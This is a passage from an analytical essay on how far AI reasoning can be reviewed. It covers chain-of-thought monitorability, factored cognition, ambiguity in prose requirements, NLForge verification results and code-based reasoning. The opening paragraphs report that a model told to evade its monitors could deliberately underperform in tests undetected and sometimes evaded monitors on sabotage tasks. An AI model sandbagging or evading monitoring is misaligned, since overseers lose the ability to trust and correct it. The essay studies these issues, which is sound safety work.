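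OpenAI has published measurements suggesting that the written chain of thought is becoming less informative in at least one respect. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding monitorability significantly lower "across most output token lengths".

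When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text. It thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which is what we would expect from the argument from sequential work.

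These tests concern misbehaviour, mostly under instructions to hide it, so they don't show that Astra's chains are a poor record of how it lays out a database. The cause of the decline is also unsettled. Kahn reports that Pachocki thinks monitoring could get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. One possible reason, given in the 2025 paper by Korbak, Pachocki and others, is that fewer tasks require models to write down their reasoning as they become able to do more complex reasoning internally.

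### When do prose steps count as white-box?

Prose steps usually meet the first condition, that people can read them, provided the reviewer gets the working text and not only the explanation attached to the answer. Whether the model relies on those steps to reach its answer depends on the task. It is most likely to do so in a long derivation where each step needs the one before, if the model does little internal looping. It is unlikely to do so for a quick judgement, even one that comes with a page of reasons.

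A reviewer can test whether a step affects the answer by editing it, as Lanham and colleagues did. If a model has written that a beam must hold 480 kilograms, the reviewer can change the figure to 960, let the model continue from there, and see whether it chooses a stronger beam. If it does, the line affects the choice. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the line or recalculated the load. Barez and colleagues add that an edited chain may be unlike anything in the model's training, in which case the result reveals little about how the model used the original. Several different edits would be better evidence than one.

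None of these experiments bears on the third condition, that someone can check the step. Checking can be useful even when the model didn't rely on what it wrote. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a diagnosis by copying similar cases and then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use the explanation to verify the diagnosis, but Barez and colleagues warn that this may lead to too much trust in the model.

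The same applies to the beam. If the written calculation shows that it can carry the load, it's strong enough however the model chose it. Faithfulness matters for questions that the calculation doesn't answer, such as why the model chose this beam when six others might also be strong enough. To answer that, the reviewer has to trust the text as a record of how the model made the choice.

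## Does it help if text is all that passes from one step to the next?

A developer can make a model rely more on its written steps by splitting the work into separate calls. The model starts each call with only the text it is given, so results from one call can reach the next only in writing.

In the earlier example of the storage room beam, one call receives the list of hooks and returns "The hooks carry 480 kilograms in total." Another receives only that sentence and a table of beams, and returns the lightest beam that is strong enough. If someone changes 480 to 960, the second call cannot recover the true figure, so its choice of beam must depend on that sentence.

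This holds only if the second call has no other information to base its answer on. If it also got a description of the room, it could ignore the sentence and choose the beam that such rooms usually have. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) say in *Iterated Decomposition* that we can know written reasoning helped cause an answer only if the later call had no other information from which it could solve the task directly. Even then, the model might not use the sentence, since a careless model might pick the most common beam in the table whatever the sentence says.

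### Factored cognition

The non-profit Ought worked on this design in 2018, at first with people doing the steps. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a scheme in which a person receives a question in a "workspace" and can take notes, reply or ask sub-questions, which other people answer in their own workspaces. Each person has perhaps 15 minutes and knows only the question and the answers to their own sub-questions. The time limit is meant to stop anyone from building up knowledge that isn't in the record.

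Ought hoped that software would learn to imitate these small moves. A large enough tree of them might then solve problems beyond any one person, using only steps that people endorse. Ought accepted that the trees could grow exponentially because it planned to have trained models stand in for whole branches rather than run the trees in full. This saves computation but loses part of the record, because nothing is written between a branch's question and the model's answer.

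By 2022 language models could do many of the steps, and Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) made a broader case for "process-based" systems, which Ought defined as "built on human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". The alternative is to train a system on its final results, but these come far too late for a thirty-year forecast. Ought also expected capable systems to learn to game whatever measure of success people used.

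Reppert and colleagues at Ought tried the approach on Elicit, Ought's research assistant. They ran a simple chain of calls on papers whose right answers they knew, used the record of each failure to find the call that had gone wrong, and improved that call. One task was to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The existing version answered from the one paragraph it ranked as most relevant and got 71% of 48 trials right. In all 14 failures, it had missed the passage that most clearly mentioned the placebo.

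The new version asked the question about every paragraph and combined the answers. It also worked through the groups in each trial, as the researchers did when they read a paper themselves. Accuracy rose to 98%, but the record showed that nearly all of the gain came from checking every paragraph rather than from the steps modelled on the researchers' reasoning. A plain search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%.

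The calls had a clearer advantage in describing the placebo, where accuracy rose from 25% to 65%, compared with 10% for the word search, though on only 20 trials. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70% on questions about how well patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. Part of these last two gains came from adding worked examples to the prompt, which has little to do with splitting up the work.

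The record helped the developers find faults. But they knew which runs to look into because they always had the correct answers, which a reviewer of a new design doesn't have.

### Do models use the text more when the calls are separate?

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared separate model calls with an ordinary chain of thought, using one Anthropic model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In "factored decomposition", the model split a question into sub-questions, answered each in a fresh call, and then received the original question with all the sub-answers. A middle version used the same sub-question and answer format but kept everything in one call.

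| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions, one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions, separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes came from the format, and separating the calls added only about five points. Separation did much more to reduce the influence of the user's wrong suggestion, because the calls that answered the sub-questions never received it. The suggestion still had some effect, probably because the model had the whole question when it chose the sub-questions and when it gave the final answer.

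That last call also helps to explain why two thirds of the planted mistakes changed nothing. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, and the sub-answers gave 1996 and 2004. If 1996 is changed to 2006, a model that has learned the real date can still answer correctly. (Changing it to 1998 shouldn't affect the answer anyway.) So this version didn't meet the condition that Reppert and colleagues set, because its design didn't guarantee that the answer depended on the text.

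The separate calls also lowered accuracy by about four points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and that the model sometimes asked them again instead of rewording them. A newer model might well do better.

### Cognitive Emulation

The company Conjecture proposed something similar in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It wanted to build AI systems out of simpler parts that reason as people do, and to minimize "Magic", its word for computation that nobody understands. Developers would keep track of any Magic they couldn't avoid, much as programmers in the language Rust must mark code that skips the usual memory checks as "unsafe". Conjecture hoped that developers could then predict what a system could do and limit it to roughly human abilities. It withheld most technical details because it thought other companies were racing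 to build more powerful AI.

By December 2024 this was the last of five phases in a longer plan. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) reported a fair amount of work on it but put more basic tools first. One of these tools, which they called "an early proof of concept", was CTAC, a programming language with built-in calls to language models.

Leahy and Alfour also gave an example of a readable system becoming hard to follow. In Voyager, GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing short pieces of code and reusing them. Some of these had sensible names, such as `craftChest.js`, but the collection also came to include `catchFiveFishSafely.js` and `mineFiveCoalOresV2.js`, which they considered badly designed.

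### What stays inside a call

The computation inside each call is still hidden. A reviewer can see that a call received "480 kilograms" and returned "beam C", but not how it got from one to the other.

The model may also interpret the text differently from the reviewer. Suppose one call sorts a list of intervals by end point and returns it with the note "sorted", and the next call merges them as if they were sorted by start point. A reviewer who also takes "sorted" to mean by start point will approve the note. The merged list will then be wrong even though the reviewer could see everything that passed between the calls.

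Training can make this worse. Ought conceded that developers could nearly always improve a system by training all its parts together on the final result, but argued that the parts would then soon lose their separate meanings. Its example was MuZero, a game-playing program with a part that looks like a model of the game's rules. Because the parts were trained together to choose winning moves, that part need not represent the game in a way a person would recognize. If the same happened to a chain of language-model calls, later calls would still depend on the text, but its words might no longer mean what they appear to mean. Ought argued this but did not measure the effect.

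Smaller steps limit how much reasoning a call can leave unwritten, since a call that returns a single word has little room for a long derivation. But it can still draw on everything the model learned in training. For example, "Which of these two beams suits a storage room better?" is a small step, and it may contain the whole preference that the reviewer wanted explained.

### What finer steps cost

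Finer steps require more calls, and each call can introduce an error. If each call is right 99% of the time and any error spoils the result, a chain of 100 calls is right only about 37% of the time. Models can also fail to combine the steps correctly. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that models got about 40% of the full questions wrong even when they could answer every sub-question correctly. Writing out the sub-questions narrowed this gap.

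Developers can recover reliability by repeating each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake. The system sampled each move repeatedly and accepted one only when it had enough votes. Each move needed at least three votes, so the whole solution took more than three million samples.

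Voting works well against occasional slips, but if every copy of the model misreads "sorted" in the same way, voting will select the wrong answer. The puzzle also has a known procedure with one right move at each step, which is rarely true of design work.

A text record can also take a long time to read. At ten seconds a move, a person would need well over a year of full-time work to go through the record of that puzzle. One reader of Ought's post objected that people's limited time for supervision might be better spent on specifying the desired outcome than on improving long processes. That seems right where people can observe the outcome soon and agree on what they want, but specifying the outcome doesn't help much with the thirty-year forecast.

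### Thinking that isn't in words

A deeper objection is that the hard part of thinking isn't verbal. An engineer may look at a plan and feel that the span is too long before being able to say why. If most difficult thinking is like this, splitting a task into written steps separates out the easy parts and leaves the hard part inside whichever model call comes up with the idea.

Both organisations conceded some of this. Ought considered problems from the middle of a mathematics textbook particularly hard. Someone who has worked through the earlier chapters has built up concepts and habits that make such a problem manageable, and Ought had no clear way to replace these with notes passed between people who each have 15 minutes. Leahy and Alfour thought style would be too painful to write out as code, and wanted to train it into the model instead.

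The usual reply is that people can check a step without knowing how anyone found it. A language-model agent produced the lemma about merging sorted intervals, and Lean could check the proof whatever had happened inside the agent. On this view, the text only has to contain enough for a check, not a record of the thinking.

### Is checking easier than doing?

The strength of that reply depends on how often checking work is easier than doing it. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) argued that people who hand over thinking they couldn't have done themselves get poor results by default. Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that this "proves way too much", because most office jobs consist of thinking that someone else has handed over, and it's often easier to be confident that work is right than to do it.

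Wentworth answered that in most such cases the client could have done the work, is buying something standardized, or only wants to impress people who can't judge the work. Paulson pointed out that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone. Wentworth replied that what matters is whether the person in charge could do any single piece of the work. He guessed, with little evidence, that Steve Jobs more or less could.

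The commenter DirectedEvolution had a simpler explanation, that anyone can see whether a phone makes calls. Similarly, an ordinary trial can show whether a vaccine works, however hard it was to invent. Louis XV had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but in his day there was no standard way to tell a good treatment from a bad one.

Wentworth's own example was his uncle, who runs a septic business and paid a developer for an app to keep track of customers. The app was slow and buggy. Simon Fischer remarked that people can notice such problems without writing code. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed, but his uncle couldn't tell in advance which developers were competent, and would have had to pay for another whole app each time he tried a new one. He probably also didn't know how much better the app could have been.

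Fischer also mentioned interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a much stronger prover and can catch false claims about problems it couldn't solve itself. Wentworth replied that these results assume a formally stated problem, while in practice the trouble is usually whether the statement matches what the client wants. Fischer mostly agreed, but thought this showed that the difficulty was in specifying and verifying, and didn't refute the general claim that checking is easier.

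In a later review, Vanessa Kosoy defended that general claim by arguing that if understanding a good idea were no easier than having it, nobody could persuade others of a correct solution. She also agreed with Wentworth that an expert might deceive a client who knows too little to notice.

Both sides are partly right, and a single design can contain steps of each kind. A reviewer can check "the hooks carry 480 kilograms" by multiplying two numbers. Checking "these are all the loads on the beam" means looking for loads that the list leaves out, which is nearly the same work as drawing up the list. A structural engineer might ask at once about snow on the roof, while someone without that training could read the sentence repeatedly and find nothing wrong.

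## How well can a step written in prose be checked?

A reviewer has to decide what a prose step means before checking it. Two careful reviewers may interpret it differently without either noticing. Software engineers have long studied this problem in requirements documents, which describe what a system must do, usually in ordinary language. Like a step in a model's written design, a requirement is a short statement that later work relies on.

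### Kinds of ambiguity

A word can have more than one sense. Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001), in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, give the example of a device on which pressing two buttons together means that "the alarm is turned off". The phrase could mean that the current sound stops or that the device can no longer raise alarms.

A sentence can also have more than one structure. To adapt another of their examples, suppose a system must raise an alert for aircraft that are "non-friendly and on an unknown mission or near restricted airspace". A friendly aircraft near restricted airspace sets off the alert if "and" groups first, but not if "or" does. Brackets would remove the ambiguity, as they do in code, but people rarely use them this way in English.

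Words such as "all", "a" and "not" can be ambiguous in scope, meaning how much of the sentence they govern. "All sections have a hallway" could mean that every section shares one hallway or that each has its own. "All valves shall not be open during refilling" could require every valve to be shut, or only forbid having them all open at once.

Pronouns often cause confusion. "If the sensor disagrees with the controller, restart it" doesn't specify which of the two to restart. Nouns can be just as unclear, as when a document mentions "the roads" after describing several sets of roads. Tjong's *Avoiding Ambiguity in Requirements Specifications* (2008) lists "all", "any", "and", "or", "only", "it" and "they" among the words that can make a requirements document ambiguous, and it would be hard to write a page of design notes without these words.

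Most of the ambiguities that Kamsties and colleagues found in real documents came from the subject matter rather than the language. One document had 4 linguistic ambiguities and 54 that only a reader who knew the context could notice. They take an example from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, in which a rule says to shut off the pumps if the water level in a tank stays above 100 metres for more than 4 seconds. The level varies continually, so the rule could refer to the mean over those 4 seconds, the median, the root mean square or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing they had made a choice. If waves make the level swing between 99 and 109 metres every second, the mean is about 104 metres, but the minimum is 99, so the pumps keep running under the engineers' reading.

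A vague step, such as "finish the batch run within a reasonable time", is fixed by setting a limit rather than choosing between readings. Some authors classify vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, as in one taxonomy described in *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities in Natural Language* (2026), so counts of ambiguous requirements are hard to compare between studies.

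A clearly worded step can still omit something. "Open the relief valve when the pressure passes 8 bar" is unambiguous and gives an exact limit, but it doesn't specify when to close the valve. A reviewer will notice the omission only by thinking about the valve itself.

### How often do readers disagree without noticing?

De Bruijn and Dekkers (2010), in *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements*, studied a data-processing system that took about 21 person-years to build. The project failed in 2009 after an independent test team found more than 100 blocking faults, many of which the contractor blamed on ambiguous requirements. Three professionals who didn't know the project each wrote down what they thought 102 of its requirements meant. When they met to compare their readings, they agreed on 36 requirements. They had two readings of another 41 and three of the remaining 25.

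Yet ambiguity seems to have done little damage. De Bruijn and Dekkers traced 40 of the serious faults to their causes, including all five that looked likely to involve ambiguity. In 27 cases the contractor had built the software wrongly, and in five there was no requirement to follow. Only one fault came from unclear wording, a requirement that batch processing finish in a "reasonable time frame", which is vague rather than ambiguous. Improving the speed took about 550 hours, in a project that overran by 30,000. But the contractor had known from the start that the requirements were unclear and had held workshops with the customer about them, so the project provides little evidence about ambiguities that nobody notices.

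Kamsties and colleagues directly measured how often people notice ambiguities, in experiments with students at two German universities. Students who rewrote a document in a specification language noticed only 9% of its ambiguities. Reviewers with a checklist of ambiguity types found 18%, or 25% if the checklist was adapted to the kind of system. The review took a team of three 4.5 hours in total. The students who rewrote the document interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly, mostly without noticing them, and misinterpreted up to 28%.

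Ribeiro (2016), in *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, looked for ambiguities that people tend to overlook, such as those caused by plural nouns or the position of "only". Three specifications contained one every 15 pages on average, and the teams had missed them. Ribeiro then showed the ones likely to do the most harm to each project's chief requirements engineer, who said none had caused expensive damage. All the engineers seemed to have settled on the same reading without thinking about it. Ribeiro and Berry (2020), in *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, conclude that a serious requirements process is enough to bring everyone to the same reading, which is a broad claim to base on three projects, each judged by its own chief engineer.

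It may not apply to a model's design steps either. The engineers had discussed their projects at length, whereas a model and its reviewer may have exchanged only a prompt. A model trained on human writing will often choose the reading that most people would, but in the water tank example, the usual reading among software engineers can be wrong for the tank.

### Why a person or a model has to judge

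Lean applies fixed rules to the symbols of a proof and gives the same verdict whoever runs it. Ordinary language has no such rules, and its grammar doesn't even settle how the words of a sentence fit together. De Bruijn and Dekkers ran their requirements, which were in Dutch, through a parser called Alpino. It found an average of 33 possible structures for each requirement, even with a cap of 50. People discard nearly all of these without noticing, because they know what the sentence is about. (Restricted forms of English avoid much of this by limiting which sentences people can write.)

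According to *Requirements for Tools for Ambiguity Identification and Measurement in Natural Language Requirements*, a tool that searches for ambiguous wording can at best show potential ambiguities, and the user has to decide which are real.

A language model can judge a step instead, but it may not read a sentence the same way twice. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into logic five times. A solver, a program that can test whether two formulas mean the same thing, found that the translations of 12 requirements differed in meaning. One recurring cause was a pair of ranges, "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", which both seem to include 200. The differences disappeared after the system clarified the requirements, though this doesn't guarantee that the model read them as the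 manufacturer meant them. The solver could compare the readings only because the model had turned them into logic.

### How NLForge passes summaries between functions

The strongest recent test of prose as a working specification is NLForge, which Li and Song (2026) describe in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*. It uses a language model to check C and C++ programs for memory errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory or using a block after the program has freed it. The model writes prose summaries of parts of the program, then relies on them to check the rest.

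NLForge starts with the functions that call no others and works up through their callers, so the model has summaries of everything a function calls before reading that function. In each summary, the model records which memory the function allocates, frees or fills with values, and what its callers must guarantee.

Suppose a function `finish(p)` writes to the block that `p` points to and then frees it. Its summary includes the precondition "p must not have been previously freed" and the effect that it frees `p`. Another function, `save`, calls `finish(p)` twice. When the model checks `save`, it is given the summary of `finish` as comments around each call, but not the code of `finish`. The precondition holds at the first call. The model then records that `p` has been freed, so the precondition fails at the second call and the model reports an error. If `save` had received `p` from its caller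 and called `finish` only once, the precondition would have become part of the summary of `save`, and the caller would have had to meet it.

Traditional verifiers divide a program in much the same way, but use contracts written in logic. NLForge's summaries are more structured than ordinary prose. Each is a record with set fields, such as the variable and the kind of requirement, along with an English description and sometimes a code expression. For common library functions whose source code isn't available, the model gets only the function's name and writes the summary from what it learned in training.

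### What counts as a positive?

Li and Song tested NLForge on programs from SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. According to SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*, a tool receives a program and a specification, and reports that the program satisfies the specification, that it violates the specification, or that the tool can't decide.

Li and Song are inconsistent about which of these answers is "positive". In one sentence, they define a positive as a program that satisfies the property, but elsewhere they treat it as a program with an error. They credit the model with the fewest false negatives with the best "bug-detection recall", and warn that a false negative means labelling an unsafe program as safe. Their scoring formula also matches the competition's only if a positive is a program with an error. In the competition, a tool gains 1 point for finding a real violation and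 2 for confirming that a program is correct, and loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for passing a faulty program (Beyer, 2024, *Software Verification and Witness Validation*).

The mix of programs also suggests that a positive in the NLForge test means a faulty program. In the array, heap and linked-list categories that SV-COMP (2026) lists under memory safety, correct programs outnumber faulty ones by 458 to 245. The data-structure group in the NLForge test covers similar programs and has 569 negatives and 259 positives. The totals below therefore count positives as faulty programs.

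| Checker | Faulty programs caught | Faulty programs missed | False alarms | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,262 | 4 | 354 | 0 |
| NLForge with Qwen3.5-27B | 1,181 | 85 | 330 | 0 |
| NLForge with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1,160 | 106 | 424 | 0 |
| NLForge with GPT-5.4 | 1,101 | 165 | 230 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 1,174 | 0 | 0 | 247 |
| Symbiotic | 1,220 | 2 | 0 | 301 |
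| UAutomizer | 620 | 0 | 0 | 895 |

Sonnet 4.6 was almost always right when it judged a program safe, but more than a fifth of its error reports were wrong, including about half of those in the data-structure group. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, made no mistakes but left 247 programs undecided, all but one of them in that same group. The model therefore gives answers on programs that CPAchecker leaves undecided, but its error reports are least reliable on that kind of program.

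Sonnet 4.6 would score about −2,200 and CPAchecker about 3,900 under the competition's formula, ignoring the rule that a validator must confirm each correct answer. The formula's penalties suit people who want a guarantee, but someone hunting for bugs might be willing to look through 354 false alarms to find 1,262 real errors.

The four models also disagreed with one another. GPT-5.4 raised far fewer false alarms than Sonnet 4.6 but missed 165 faulty programs, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 4. Li and Song could tell which model was right because the competition supplies the correct answers, but a reviewer who asks two models to judge a new design has no correct answers to check them against.

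### What did the summaries add?

To test whether the summaries helped, Li and Song also gave three of the models each program in a single prompt, without summaries. With the summaries, the number of faulty programs missed fell from 301 to 216 across the three models, but false alarms rose from 863 to 948, so the total number of wrong answers stayed at 1,164. The summaries are still an improvement if missing a faulty program is worse than raising a false alarm.

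The effect differed by model. Qwen3.5-27B missed 97 faulty programs instead of 218, but raised many more false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed more faulty programs, 113 instead of 65, but raised fewer false alarms. The clearest gain was on about 100 programs with complicated control flow, many taken from real software such as device drivers and OpenSSL. Misses on these programs fell from 84 to 32, and false alarms fell slightly.

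So prose summaries can carry useful facts from one part of a program to another. But Li and Song didn't run the same system with formal summaries, so their result doesn't show that prose works better than logic. The gain may have come from splitting up the work. They also scored only the verdicts on whole programs, so they could have missed a false summary when the verdict was correct. They conclude that prose is a practical layer for checking by models, not a substitute for formal contracts.

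### The case for prose

Li and Song suggest that models may handle prose more consistently than formal notation because they learned from code, documentation and ordinary text. They cite a 2025 formal verification benchmark by Xu and colleagues, in which models that succeeded on over 58% of single-function tasks succeeded on only 3.69% of tasks with several functions. Newer systems may do better. For example, the agents Yao and colleagues used completed long Lean proofs about merging intervals.

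The second argument is that prose can express more than formal notation. That's true, but NLForge doesn't test it, because logic can also express a condition such as "p must not have been previously freed". The advantage would matter for an instruction such as "choose the layout that a nervous patient will find least confusing". But there is no list of correct answers for such a step, so a model's mistakes would be much harder to count.

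The third argument is that everyone can read prose. De Bruijn and Dekkers note that most stakeholders in a system don't understand formal languages well. Kamsties and colleagues add that a client's experts often can't read a formal requirement well enough to notice when it has the wrong meaning. A formal version of the pump rule might specify the minimum level exactly, but the tank's operator, who knows about the waves, might not be able to read it.

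However, the operator could also read the English version and approve it while thinking of the mean water level. Kamsties and colleagues say the most effective way to catch this kind of misunderstanding is to ask several people what a requirement means and compare their answers, though they think this is practical only for small sets of requirements. A reviewer of a model's design could use this method only for the few steps that matter most, and ask each person about a particular case, such as whether the pumps should stop when the level swings between 99 and 109 metres.

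## What does running a step as code establish?

A step written as code avoids the problem of interpretation, because a machine can run it as it stands. Since 2022, researchers have used this to improve language models' answers. The model writes a program, and software called an interpreter runs it to compute the answer.

### A word problem as a program

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, gave a model a few worked examples and then a new question. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. The worked answer is a program. With shorter names, it looks like this:

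```python
money = 23
bagels = 5
price = 3
spent = bagels * price
answer = money - spent
```

Python multiplies 5 by 3 to get 15, then subtracts 15 from 23 to get 8. The model only writes the five lines of code and doesn't calculate either number.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed nearly the same method at about the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. One of their reasons was that a model's errors accumulate over, say, 50 additions, while a short Python loop does them reliably. For some questions, they also passed the program's result back to the model. In one, a program calculated that two trains would meet after 2.05 hours, and the model then converted this to a time of day to match the multiple-choice options.

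*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu and colleagues, 2023) presented the idea as a way to avoid explanations that don't reflect how the model got its answer. A model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and a solver with fixed rules computes the answer from that chain. The method beat ordinary chains of thought on 9 of 10 benchmarks.

### How much accuracy does it add?

Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's model Codex scored 65.6% on GSM8K word problems when it wrote its steps in prose, and 72.0% when it wrote them as programs that an interpreter ran. When Codex had to generate the program's output itself, it scored 23.2%, not much better than the 19.7% it got with no steps, so most of the benefit came from running the code.

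The difference was much larger on GSM-Hard, a version that replaces one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Prose steps scored 23.1% and programs 61.2%. In 16 of 25 prose answers examined, the reasoning was almost the same as for the original question, so the main problem was the arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues later added results for GPT-4:

| Question set | Codex, prose | Codex, program | GPT-4, prose | GPT-4, program |
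|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 76.4% | 85.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 63.1% | 71.6% | 92.0% | 97.2% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 45.3% | 54.1% | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| FinQA (financial reports) | 40.4% | 64.5% | 58.2% | 74.0% |

With the stronger model, the gain almost disappeared on the simplest problems but stayed large on algebra and financial reports. These scores date from 2023 or earlier, and models have improved so much since then that the scores are weak evidence of what a current model would gain. A model that is bad at writing code can lose accuracy when it uses programs instead of prose. Gao and colleagues found that the accuracy of text-davinci-001, an early GPT-3 model, fell from 26.5% with prose to 8.6% with programs. Chen and colleagues expected prose to remain the better choice for questions that depend on common sense.

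Current systems mostly use code as one tool among several. Van Duijn and colleagues list writing and running code among the abilities of today's agents, alongside browsing the web. The harness runs the code and adds the output to the text, as in the train example. In PAL the program's output is the answer, whereas the model in an agent continues from the output and may use it correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

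### What the interpreter guarantees

Running a program establishes that its output follows from the program and its input under the rules of the programming language. Gao and colleagues describe the interpreter's work as "correct by construction, given the right program", but having the right program is a large assumption.

Their own opening example illustrates this. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The model's prose answer was that 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 loaves were left. The subtraction is right, but the returned loaves should have been added, which gives 74. If the model had made the same mistake in code, it would have written something like this:

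```python
left = baked - sold - returned
```

Python would then have returned 62 every time.

Chen and colleagues examined 198 of their method's failures on questions about financial reports. In 47% the program had the wrong values, in 33% the wrong logic, and in 15% both. In the other 5%, they thought the model's answer was correct. So all the real errors were in what the model had written, and running the programs did not expose them. *Advancing Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, overstates what execution does when it describes PAL's code as "executed to verify correctness", since running the code provides no standard to check the answer against.

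The interpreter also ignores the meaning of variable names and comments, which human readers rely on most. A program would run the same if a variable called `money_left` held the money spent. Meaningful names do help the model, though. When Gao and colleagues replaced them with single letters in the worked examples, accuracy on mathematical problems fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, and adding explanatory comments brought it back up to 69.0%.

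Running a program doesn't reveal why the model wrote it, either. *RM-PoT* (2025), which also has a model solve mathematical problems in Python, claims that this can "clearly show the reasoning process of LLM". The program does show how the computer got from the numbers to the answer. But a model that had already settled on 62 could write `answer = 62`, which runs without error and completely determines the result. This would be harder to spot in design work. In the earlier example of the director who likes steel, a program could compare frames by maintenance cost, using assumptions that favour steel, and hide the influence of the director's preference as well as a chain of thought could.

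The guarantee in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* therefore covers the step from the symbolic chain to the answer, but not the translation of the question into that chain. A university page about the project lists making the translation stage easier to interpret as a remaining challenge. *Logic-LM* (2023), which similarly translates logic problems for a solver, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

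A reader can still learn more from code than from prose about whether one step depends on another. If one line of a program adds up the load on a beam and another uses the total to pick the beam from a table, the choice has to depend on that total, and the reader can see this without editing the step to test it.

### Text that only looks like code

A model can write text that looks like a program but is never run. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a small model to reason this way. Each step has a name, such as `evaluate_rule`, with inputs and outputs in Python-like notation. But the name doesn't refer to a working function, and the model writes the output itself as text.

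The model was tested on medical calculations based on patients' notes. Some calculations used a formula, while others used a list of rules that each added points to a score. The model got 83.6% of the formula questions right, compared with 75.9% for a model trained in the same way to write prose steps. On the rule questions, the model got 43.2% right and the prose model got 38.4%.

Leng and colleagues then used Python to check the arithmetic in the model's formula steps, and 49% of the traces failed. Traces that failed were about as likely to reach the right final answer (84%) as traces that passed (83%). Many of the failures were probably due to rounding, because the check required exact equality while a final answer only had to be close enough. Still, a reader who took the formula steps for the output of a real program would be wrong for about half of the traces.

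The format is useful because a short program can count the steps and detect when one is missing, such as when the model lists five rules but evaluates only four. The number of evaluations didn't match the number of rules in 14.0% of the rule traces. Only 21% of those traces led to a right answer, compared with 47% of the traces that passed. The check therefore finds suspicious traces with little computation, but more than half of the traces it passes also lead to wrong answers. Because it compares the trace only with itself, it can't detect that the model copied the wrong blood pressure from the notes.

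### Who supplies the expected answer?

Programmers usually check a program with tests, each of which runs it on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected output. For the bakery question, the input might be the four numbers given and the expected output 74, so the program that returns 62 would fail the test.

Someone has to work out the expected answer of 74, though. If the model that misread the question also writes the test, the test will probably check for 62, and the faulty program will pass. Such a test may still catch coding mistakes, but passing it is poor evidence that the model understood the problem.

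GSM-Hard has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues changed the numbers in 1,319 questions and computed most of the new answers by putting the new numbers into PAL programs that had answered the original questions correctly. People supplied the remaining 50 answers, for questions that PAL had repeatedly failed to solve. PAL's score of 61.2% was therefore measured mostly against answers from PAL's own programs. Gao and colleagues checked 25 of the programs by hand and found them all correct, but a sample that small could easily contain no errors even if 5 or 10% of the programs were faulty.

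A correct program can also give an impossible expected answer. One original question describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, of which 12 are red. There are two fewer green cars than red ones and three times as many blue cars as green ones, and the rest are yellow. The number of yellow cars is 75 − 12 − 10 − 30 = 23. The harder version has 9,318,738 red cars but still only 75 cars in total. The same calculation gives −46,593,607 yellow cars, and this procedure treats that as the right answer.

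### The SWE-bench audits

For larger programs, the obvious source of expected behaviour is the tests that the project's developers wrote. SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding problems, relies on such tests. Each problem is a reported fault or request from an open-source Python project that the developers have since resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, without breaking those that already passed. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

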